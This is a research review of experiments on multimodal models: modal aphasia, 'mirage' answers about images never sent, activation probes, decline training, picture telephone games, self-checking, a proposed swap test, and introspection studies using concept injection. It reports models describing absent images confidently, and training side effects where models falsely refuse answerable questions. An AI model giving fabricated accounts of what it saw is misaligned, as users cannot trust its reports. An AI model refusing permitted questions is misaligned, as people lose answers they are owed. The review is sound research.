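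Bagel's result is less clean than the others because training it on one task alone destroyed its ability at the other, so the researchers had to mix in standard training data for both. The Decoder reports the same problem in another project, where training a model only to generate pictures made its understanding collapse. The swaps imply that correcting what a model says about an object may not correct how it draws the object. For the same reason, Aerni and colleagues warn that a safeguard applied only to text may leave unwanted content reachable through images.

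### Whether better training closes the gap

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, bears on whether models share knowledge more freely between drawing and describing when they are trained on everything together than when drawing is added to a finished language model. It trained models from scratch on mixtures of text, image-reading and image-drawing data. More image-reading data markedly improved the models' drawing, while more drawing data had roughly no effect on their image reading or language. These results are scores on broad benchmarks, so knowledge of particular facts could still transfer without changing the average.

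Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, invented 350 facts in seven categories and taught them to three unified models through pictures alone. For instance, a prompt asked for "Arvenbrock's jersey", and the training picture showed a jersey with the number 10, which no caption mentioned. The researchers then asked for the number in words. Two of the models, GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1, were not in the studies above. SenseNova-U1 works without the separate pretrained image encoders that most unified models use.

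After this training, SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it correctly in words. Over all seven categories, it drew 61% of the facts correctly and answered 20% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 16%. Li and colleagues count this as some direct transfer from pictures to language, but the evidence is thin. The clearest case is the category on which of two countries on a map is larger, where SenseNova-U1 got 34 of 50 questions right and guessing would get 25. The other two models scored below the guessing rate on average.

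In the next experiment, the researchers split the invented facts in half, gave the models written questions and answers about one half, and tested them on the other half, which the models had still seen only in pictures. SenseNova-U1 now got all 25 of the remaining map questions right, and 68% of the questions about the shapes of badges, where guessing gives 20%. It must have stored these answers while learning to draw, and the practice on other facts made them available for written answers. All three models still got none of the questions about jersey numbers and book titles right.

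A second kind of training example worked better on average. In these examples, the model reasoned in text, drew a picture, read what the picture showed and then answered, all within one reply. In the tests, the model still had to answer in text without drawing. GLM-Omni improved most, from 12% to 64% on badge shapes and from 0% to 40% on the arrangement of stripes on flags. When the researchers kept the same examples but stopped training GLM-Omni to produce the pictures in them, its average score fell from 27% to 14%.

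### Drawing before describing

Aerni and colleagues proposed having the model draw the thing first and then describe the drawing, which would reduce the need for this kind of transfer. In September 2025 they tried a crude version by telling ChatGPT to "first visualize" each poster and then describe it. This did not help; the descriptions still had far more errors than the drawings, and only the descriptions contained major inventions. But ChatGPT could not generate images during its reasoning at the time, so the instruction may not have changed how it produced the descriptions.

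Wen and colleagues tested more than 30 models on about 3,000 questions about images the models were given. They found that drawing an intermediate picture before answering usually lowered accuracy, because a mistake in the picture could lead to a wrong answer. Drawing helped with some spatial problems, visual illusions and tasks that took several steps. The models had an image to start from in these tests, whereas describing a poster depends on what the model remembers.

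To test whether the remedy works for memory, Li and colleagues let the models draw before answering questions about the held-back facts, after the practice that mixed drawing and answering. The table shows the average percentage correct at each stage. The first two columns cover all 350 facts, and the others cover only the half without written answers, so differences of a few points between the two groups mean little.

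| Model | Drawings, after pictures only | Words, after pictures only | Words, after written practice | Words, after mixed practice | Drawing first, after mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 31.4 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Drawing first helped all three models, and it was the only thing that helped with the jersey numbers. Accuracy on those rose from zero to 36% for GLM-Omni, 20% for SenseNova-U1 and 4% for Bagel. Accuracy on book titles stayed at zero even when the models drew first, although SenseNova-U1 had drawn 78% of the titles correctly after the first training. Drawing first is therefore a partial remedy for models that have been specially trained to use it.

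At least some models were also more likely to answer a question correctly when they drew the same fact correctly. After the mixed practice, SenseNova-U1 answered 44% of the questions correctly when its separate drawing of the fact was right, and 8% when the drawing was wrong. This comparison pools all seven categories, so part of the difference may be due to some categories being easier both to draw and to answer. Even when the drawing was right, all three models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

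All these experiments ask about stable facts, such as what a poster looks like or which number is on a jersey. The dog's red scarf is different because its colour depended on the noise in a single run. A unified model that could put everything it had stored into words might report that it usually draws such scarves red, and so reach the 70% limit for a blind description. Modal aphasia could keep it well below that limit, since the habit might show in its drawings but not in its answers. Drawing the dog again before answering would not solve the problem, because the new scarf might be blue, whereas any good drawing of the *Matrix* poster will show the same poster. To describe the first drawing of the dog, the model needs that drawing in its context, and it would then be reading an image rather than recalling one.

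## Experiments that test whether a description comes from the image

A model can have an image in its context and still describe it from the prompt and general knowledge. Researchers have tested how convincing such a description can be by asking models about images that were never provided.

### Questions about images nobody sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions that need an image, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and licence plates. They sent only the text of the questions, usually with no hint that an image was missing, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An answer counted as a mirage if it was written as if the model had seen the image, without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. GPT-5 classified the answers. Averaged over the categories,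 every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases more often than it reported normal findings or declined, so it was not simply describing the most ordinary image of each kind.

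Small changes to the wording made mirages more common. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through developer interfaces, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one removed this advantage.

This is worrying for generated pictures, because an assistant model that has just called an image tool has a record that the picture is finished, which is an even stronger cue. That record may well encourage mirages as much as the line about attachments did, although Asadi and colleagues only asked about images that a user might have uploaded.

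The researchers also removed the images from six standard tests of image and video understanding. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, for example, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans, so a model that got 75% right with the scans would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

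They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed, and then tested it on new questions from the same collection. It did better than the leading multimodal models, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result. The questions evidently contained clues to their answers, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model used the images.

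Asadi and colleagues made the test fairer by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions. The filter is strict, since if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% right with the images, down from 61.5% on the full test and below the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because it often gave the same answer with the image as without it, and the filter had kept only questions where that answer was wrong.

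A reader can't spot a mirage from the model's written reasoning. When a model has no image, its reasoning seldom mentions the clues it used. It describes an image from which the chosen answer would follow, in the same style and with the same confidence as a real description. Asadi and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no noticeable difference between mirages and real descriptions. Their explanation is that training rewards a model for producing the right words whether or not it used the image to get them.

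They also found that GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They take this to mean that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there. The instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which may also have affected the scores. Still, a test that asks a model to guess may underestimate how well it can describe a picture without seeing it.

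### Whether activations reveal a mirage

A model's activations might show whether it used the image, even when its words don't. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, using answers the models gave with the image present. Nobody can observe directly whether a model used the image for a given answer, so the researchers asked each question again without the image. They labelled the original answer a mirage if the answer and most of the wording stayed the same, and sighted if the model now said it needed an image. They set unclear cases aside.

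They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations. A probe might succeed just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages, so they paired two wordings of the same question about the same image, one that had produced a mirage and one that had not.

With these pairs, the simplest probes on the models' main layer outputs were right 65–75% of the time for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the words of the answers was right 58–67% of the time for Ovis and 45–59% for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the label that the words don't, but sometimes very little. On one medical benchmark, the probe for Ovis scored 68% and the word classifier 67%.

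Another type of probe used the difference between the activations in runs with and without the image, and was correct up to 97% of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from the labels, because the researchers also created those by comparing the two runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image in its activations and answers from that. They offer this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is a correlation between activations and labels. Altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes would give stronger evidence. The concept-injection studies in "Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states" produce false reports by altering activations in this way.

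### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models are trained. Let Q be a question, V the image it is about and A the answer. Training penalises a model when it gives the correct answer a low probability. For the best possible model that looks at the image, the average penalty is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. For the best possible model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds:

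H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The invented generator draws the dog's scarf red 70 times in 100, blue 20 times and green 10 times. When asked about the colour, a model that ignores the image misses 1.16 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the question is whether a beach picture shows sand, and the answer is yes 99% of the time, it misses only 0.08 bits. Training mainly on questions like the second one therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. Ordinary training also never pairs a question with a missing or wrong image, so the model doesn't learn what to do in that case.

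Their remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second trains the language model to answer when a question comes with its own image, and to decline when it comes with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, for instance) or a wrong image of a different kind.

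The researchers did 15 training runs on ten models. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate for black and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and a comparison with 420 human labels suggests that it overcounted mirages both before and after training.

As a side effect, the models also refused to answer some questions about the right image. The table shows the average over four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

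| Image given | What the rate measures | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirages | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Right | False refusals | 2.6 | 14.8 |

False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across these four runs. In the run with the lowest mirage rate overall, InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of questions about the right image, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

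The wrong images were an essential part of the training. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was taught to decline only black images, it still produced mirages for about 92% of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall mirage rate at 77%.

An assistant model that never receives its own picture is closest to the first row of the table, where training worked best, although the models in that test received a black image rather than no image. The wrong-image tests also differ from swapping a red scarf for a green one. A question about the scarf still makes sense after the swap, so the model should report the new colour. A model that has learned only to decline unsuitable images might not do this.

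### Telephone games with pictures

Those studies used existing images, but some experiments use generated ones in a version of the telephone game. A model draws a picture from a text, a model describes the picture without seeing the text, and the description becomes the prompt for the next picture.

In the main experiments of *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o described the pictures and DALL·E 3, another OpenAI model, drew them. The researchers did the same with a pair of models from StepFun and a pair from the makers of Qwen, and ran some examples with GPT-4o's built-in image generation.

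Each game started with a description combining two common things. For each pair of things, the researchers played three games of five rounds and measured

F = (number of descriptions that mention both things) / 15

Of the 400 pairs tried with the OpenAI models, 246 had an F below 1, so at least one of the things went missing at some point. In one example the reader described a cow as a pig, and in another the generator drew a balloon instead of a cherry. Even in games that started with a single thing, that thing had disappeared or turned into something else after five rounds in 26.4% of cases.

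A small loss each round can add up to that last figure. If the chance of losing the main subject of the picture was the same in every round, it was about 6% per round, so most single descriptions would have been right about the main subject.

Zhao and colleagues think both models favour combinations that were common in their training. The model describing the image may report a pig because pigs are common in similar scenes, and the model generating it may draw what usually goes with the rest of the scene. In support of this, pairs that survived in one company's models tended to survive in other companies' models too, with correlations of about 0.5. Similarity in meaning or appearance between the two things in a pair hardly predicted survival. The researchers scored the descriptions and not the pictures, so they can't always tell which model lost something.

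Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau played much longer games with two unrelated models, using Stable Diffusion XL to draw the pictures and LLaVA to describe them. One starting prompt was about a person alone in nature who finds an old book with exactly eight pages, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025). According to the study's abstract, which bikenaga quotes in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, 700 games of 100 rounds ended with only 12 dominant kinds of picture. These included city views, grand buildings and country landscapes, according to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026).

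Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the same happened with four other generators and four other describers. In games of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different generic scene hundreds of rounds later. Hintze mostly blames the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph.

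These endings are weak evidence of how accurate any one description is. If each round preserves the colour of the scarf 95% of the time, the colour survives five rounds in 77% of games and 100 rounds in fewer than 1%. Some details are also lost by omission. A description that leaves out the scarf may still be true, but the next generator could then draw any scarf or none.

The reader in these games also doesn't see the original prompt. An assistant model in a conversation usually does, so it can guess what the image shows even if it reads the image poorly. The games therefore measure how much information is lost in reading and drawing, but testing whether a description relies on the prompt requires a separate experiment.

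### Models that check their own pictures

A unified multimodal model can both generate an image and read it. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that such models understand images more reliably than they generate them, and *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) reports that they can recognise details they fail to draw. A model might therefore catch its own mistakes by looking at its picture afterwards.

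Ye, An and colleagues (2026), in *MODUS*, tested this with a unified model built on Bagel. The model drew four pictures for each prompt and scored each one by how confidently it could locate the requested objects and answer questions about them. The researchers kept the highest-scoring picture. This raised the result on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, from 0.81 to 0.84. Selecting pictures only by confidence in locating objects gave 0.82.

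The gain is small, and the original Bagel scored 0.86 on the same test without any checking. But the gain still suggests that the model's judgements depended on the pictures, at least for the objects in the prompt. All four pictures came from the same prompt, so a model that scored them from the prompt alone would have chosen at random, and the result would have stayed at about 0.81.

Other methods use the model's reading of the picture to correct or train its drawing. In *Understanding-in-Generation* (2025), the model compares its picture with each part of the prompt, notes a missing object or a wrong colour, and writes an editing instruction to fix it. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* trains the drawing side of a model with rewards from its reading side. Neither method would flag the dog's red scarf, and nor would a product's self-check.

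A model's text and picture can also disagree. *STBridge* (2026) describes models that produce both in response to an editing instruction. Sometimes the text describes the requested change correctly but the picture lacks it, or the picture contains the change but the text doesn't mention it.

Training a model on its own judgements has a further risk. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) discuss a study of multimodal models that learned from the consistency of their own answers. The answers became more consistent, but the models relied on expectations from language and made too little use of the images. From this and many studies of text and code, Chen and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is unreliable without some external signal, such as a test that a program must pass.

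The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. *UniCorn* (2026) includes an evaluation called UniCycle, in which a grader checks answers to questions about an image but is told to judge them only by the prompt. This is reasonable for testing whether a prompt's content is preserved when a model draws it and then reads the image. But if the prompt asks for a blue scarf and the model draws a red one, under these rules the accurate answer "red" is wrong and the correct answer is "blue", which a model could give without looking at the image.

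### The swap test

A test of whether a description comes from the picture should change the picture and keep the prompt the same. The wrong-image tests by Ahmed and colleagues are similar, but the models had not made the images, and the images no longer fitted the questions. A tester could use the following procedure for a picture that an assistant has just generated.

1. Choose features that the prompt left open, such as the colour of the scarf. If the assistant model rewrote the user's request, check the rewritten prompt as well.
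2. Remove the picture from the conversation and ask about the feature many times, to collect blind descriptions. Because asking for a guess can change a model's answers, ask the question in its normal form too.
3. Put the original picture back and ask the same question in the same words.
4. Edit a copy of the picture so that only the chosen feature is different, put it in place of the original and ask again. Use a fresh copy of the conversation each time, or the model may simply repeat its earlier answer. The file name must not give the colour away.
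5. Show both pictures to a second model that has seen neither the prompt nor the conversation, and ask it the same question.

The following numbers are invented. A tester has 100 pictures of the dog with a red scarf and makes a copy of each with a green scarf. When asked the scarf's color without a picture, the assistant model answers "blue" 80 times in 100, "red" 15 times and "green" 5 times. The table shows how three kinds of reporter that all answer this way without a picture would answer when the pictures are in the conversation.

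| Reporter (invented numbers) | Answers for the red scarf: red / blue / green | Answers for the green scarf: red / blue / green | Increase in "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 98 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 98 | 97 |
| Blind | 15 / 80 / 5 | 15 / 80 / 5 | 0 |
| Partly prompt-driven | 66 / 32 / 2 | 6 / 32 / 62 | 60 |

The sighted reporter's answers change when the scarf does, apart from a few reading mistakes, and the blind reporter's don't. The partly prompt-driven reporter takes its answer from the picture 60% of the time and otherwise gives the answer it would have given without the picture.

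The last column recovers that 60%. Let g be the share of answers that come from the picture, and b the chance of saying "green" blind. If the reporter reads colours correctly whenever it looks, then

Pr("green" | green scarf) = g + (1 − g)b

Pr("green" | red scarf) = (1 − g)b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves g, so the tester doesn't need to know b. With 100 pictures of each colour, an observed increase of 60 points has a margin of error of about 10 points.

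Accuracy on the original pictures alone could mislead. If the scarves had been blue, the partly prompt-driven reporter would have been right 92% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) and looked almost as good as the sighted one. Green is a good choice for the copies because the assistant model seldom answers "green" without seeing the picture.

The second model shows whether the test is fair. Suppose it answers "red" for 99 of the originals and "green" for 98 of the copies. Then the colours are easy to read, and a poor edit can't explain the partly prompt-driven reporter's mistakes. If the second model also made many mistakes, the edit might be too faint, or the feature too small for current vision encoders. The second model should be different from the assistant model, so that the two are less likely to have the same weaknesses. A person should also check some of the pictures.

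If the assistant model's answers don't change at all, it may have ignored the picture or never received it. The swap test can't distinguish these cases, but the token counts described in "What published system designs let the model see" might. A model may also check the image for one feature and guess another, so the tester should repeat the test for features such as the direction the dog faces, changing one at a time.

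In many products, a tester can't replace the picture that the image tool returned. Uploading the edited copy would only test whether the assistant model can read an uploaded image. The tester can instead generate many pictures from the same prompt and rely on random noise to vary the scarf's colour. If the assistant model says "green" much more often when the scarf is green than when it is red, its answers depend on something that varies with the picture. The prompt sent to the generator must be identical every time, because otherwise the assistant model might write "green scarf" into some of the prompts and later repeat the colour from there.

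## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states

An assistant model that never receives its picture might still get information from the internal states it had while working on the request, much as a person with closed eyes can say what they meant to draw. Researchers have tested whether language models can report such states, mostly with words instead of pictures, by asking about states that the experimenter can check.

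### What counts as privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a language model to have privileged access to information. An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover the information reliably, and the model must be able to access it because its activations or sampling process encode it.

An outsider with the right equipment might also read the information from the activations. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore compare the model with outsiders who use no more computation than it does. If H is the internal state, R the model's report and G an outsider's guess, the condition is

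Pr(R = H) > Pr(G = H)

for every method of guessing that costs no more than the model's own and uses no special knowledge of the situation. The person who ran the experiment has such knowledge, so she doesn't count as an outsider.

Suppose the assistant model writes many prompts that mention a scarf but no colour, and its activations represent a particular colour each time. If an outsider who reads the prompts can guess that colour, say, 40% of the time, the model's claims about it must be right more often than that to count as evidence that the model can report its internal states. A model that always answers "red" because scarves are often red would not be reporting an internal state, even when it was right.

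Lindsey requires that a report depend on the internal state and not on the model's earlier outputs, and that the model register the state before putting it into words. Lindsey illustrates the second requirement with a model whose activations someone has altered to make it say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin with the ordinary words "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the alteration. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before writing the last word.

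### The dispute over temperature

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature. It usually replied that it had no such setting. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

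Comșa and Shanahan count these correct answers as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the style affected the answer. They do not count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done that, and the detail most likely came from the many descriptions in its training data of how people write.

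Song and colleagues think the models infer their temperature from the text they have written, as any reader could, rather than detecting it directly. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants.

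In a second test, the same four models were given a sentence and its prompt and judged the temperature used to generate the sentence. Some of the sentences had been written by other models. The model that wrote a sentence did no better than the others, and none beat chance. These results are compatible with Comșa and Shanahan's, because they had picked their examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure accuracy. A model can sometimes infer its temperature correctly from the style of its text, but not reliably, and another model could make the same inference from the same text.

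Temperature is also a hard case for introspection. It takes effect only after the network has computed how likely each next word is, so the model's activations contain no trace of it until the chosen words come back as input. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can report states that its activations do contain. But the case closely resembles that of an assistant model looking at a picture from a separate generator. The assistant might see a grey picture and conclude that the seed favoured grey, as could anyone else who saw the picture.

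### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection tests whether a model can report an internal state that the preceding text doesn't reveal. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, first obtained an activation pattern for each of 50 words. For "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting list of numbers, called a concept vector, represents dust in particular.

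In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The prompt was identical with and without an injection, so an outsider could not tell from reading it whether a thought had been injected.

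A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine released Claude models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

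An injected vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The vector might also have made Opus 4.1 more likely to talk about dust, with the claim to detect a thought serving only as a way to bring it up. Another test therefore used a prompt inviting the model to discuss any concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

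The model failed much more often than it succeeded. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", it denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high injection strengths, it sometimes treated the concept as part of its surroundings. When the concept was "dust", for example, it claimed that there was a faint speck of dust. Opus 4.1 also needed to be told about the experiment. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Even in a successful trial, the experiment confirms only that the model detected the injected concept and named it. The model may be confabulating when it claims that a thought felt intense or out of place.

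In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the thought or to copy out the sentence. All the models could do both more often than chance would predict, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. They could therefore keep an injected concept apart from text they had read, at least some of the time. (Lindsey also tested whether models disown words that someone else has put into their replies, which "Experiments on whether models recognise their own outputs" covers.)

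### Reports that improve with training

Altering activations is artificial, and some researchers have looked for self-knowledge without it. According to Comșa and Shanahan, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted themselves better than they predicted other models, though the effect was small and held only for short tasks. This could be privileged access, but *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that such an advantage may come from differences between the models, such as their training data, rather than from introspection.

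Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked at what changes inside a model when its self-reports become accurate. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine by noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute i had a secret weight pᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

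U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's price, noise level and so on, and the fraction puts all the attributes on the same scale. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose as each character would. They never trained it to state the weights. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

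After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it actually used. After 3,000 steps, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The weights were random, so they were hard to guess by common sense, and the model could not read its earlier choices because they were in other conversations. Training the model to act on the preferences had also taught it to describe them.

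The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, teaching each pair the preferences of one new character. One model in each pair was built on the early version and the other on the later version. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The similarity score is 1 if the same parts contribute to both in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task's performance in the models with accurate reports, and these models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same effect.

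This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices shared a cause inside the model. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. All the accurate models were also built on the version with more training, which may account for some of the difference. Size also mattered, since only the largest of five Qwen3 models trained in the same way began to describe the new preferences accurately.

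For image generation, this result is more relevant to whether a model can report its habits than to whether it can report what happened in one particular run, because the questions concerned stable preferences, like a tendency to draw scarves red. The result is more hopeful than the findings on modal aphasia, where training on drawing seldom gave models the words for what they had learned. But the choices here were already about written descriptions, so the models did not have to transfer knowledge from pictures to text.

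### Clues in the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that successful reports often have a simpler explanation than introspection. They began with experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. The model may be able to predict these labels from the input alone, without privileged access to its internal states, because its activations depend on the input.

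One of these experiments paired a fact the model knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, with a false statement that the capital was Rome. The label recorded how strongly the activations favoured the true answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the model's initial encodings of the two names "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the classifier predicted the label with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. In another experiment, about descriptions of right and wrong actions, they assigned labels at random before computing the direction in the activations that the model had to predict. This removed the connection with the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the most common label.

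Concept injection avoids this objection because the prompt contains no clue to the injected concept. Singh and colleagues ask what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true or false together. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added what they call a "gaslight" condition, in which the activations were normal but the prompt included a strange claim that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

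Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models, reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only that there was or was not an injection. They also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. That mistake is understandable, because the strange prompt does change the activations and the models had no other way to say that something was odd. But even when the researchers added "a manipulation of the prompt" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models this way, because only Anthropic has the access needed to alter their activations.

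They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate because the internal state caused it, and would use information that outsiders lacked, but the program would not represent its own states as states. Lindsey similarly requires that a model register a state before describing it, but claims only indirect evidence that this happens. Binder's models would also fall short by this standard if they predict their behaviour by simulating the reply they would give, even though the simulation would be private.

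In a related study, Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their own activations. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without saying that the score came from the models' activations. An outsider reading the conversation could not work out what the score measured. The models occasionally moved their activations in the rewarded direction, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. Lindsey found that Claude's activations represented aquariums more strongly when prompted to think about them while writing something else, but in that experiment anyone who read the prompt would have known what to look for.

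Singh and colleagues ask for better controls and for evidence about the mechanism behind a report, but they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. Atkinson and colleagues provide evidence about the mechanism, though from a model with special training. Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided such training because it may create a mechanism for one task only. A general sense that something is unusual does not explain how Opus 4.1 could name the right concept. The name might come from ordinary steering, the tendency of an injected concept to turn up in whatever a model writes. Singh and colleagues report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make a similar distinction, arguing that models detect that something happened but cannot identify what. To test whether steering explains the name, an experimenter has to measure how often the model names the concept when nobody asks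 about injected thoughts.

### Telling an injected thought from a visible object

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with six open models that can read images. They also asked whether a model can tell an injected concept from something in an image. Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring. This ability matters for the scarf because an assistant model that looks at its picture may also have internal states left over from writing the prompt.

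On each trial the model received an image and a prompt explaining that researchers sometimes inject thoughts, which are separate from the image. It had to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought. In the basic condition the image was plain grey. The researchers built concept vectors much as Lindsey had, for 150 things that are easy to picture, and added them while the model wrote its answer:

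h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here h is the list of activations at one position in one layer, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. With α = 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the original activations. Scaling by ‖h‖ makes strengths comparable between layers, whose activations differ greatly in size. The researchers chose the best layer and strength for each model using 50 of the concepts and kept the other 100 for checking.

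An answer counted as correct if the model reported an injection, named the concept as the thought and did not name it as the visible object. Gemma-3-27B correctly identified 34.7% of the concepts. It identified 33.0% of the 100 concepts held out for checking, so the choice of settings does not explain the result. It reported an injection in three of the 972 trials without one. Injecting random vectors of the same strength never led the model to report an injection, and injecting the concept vectors never changed a correct "no" to a "yes" on 100 unrelated questions.

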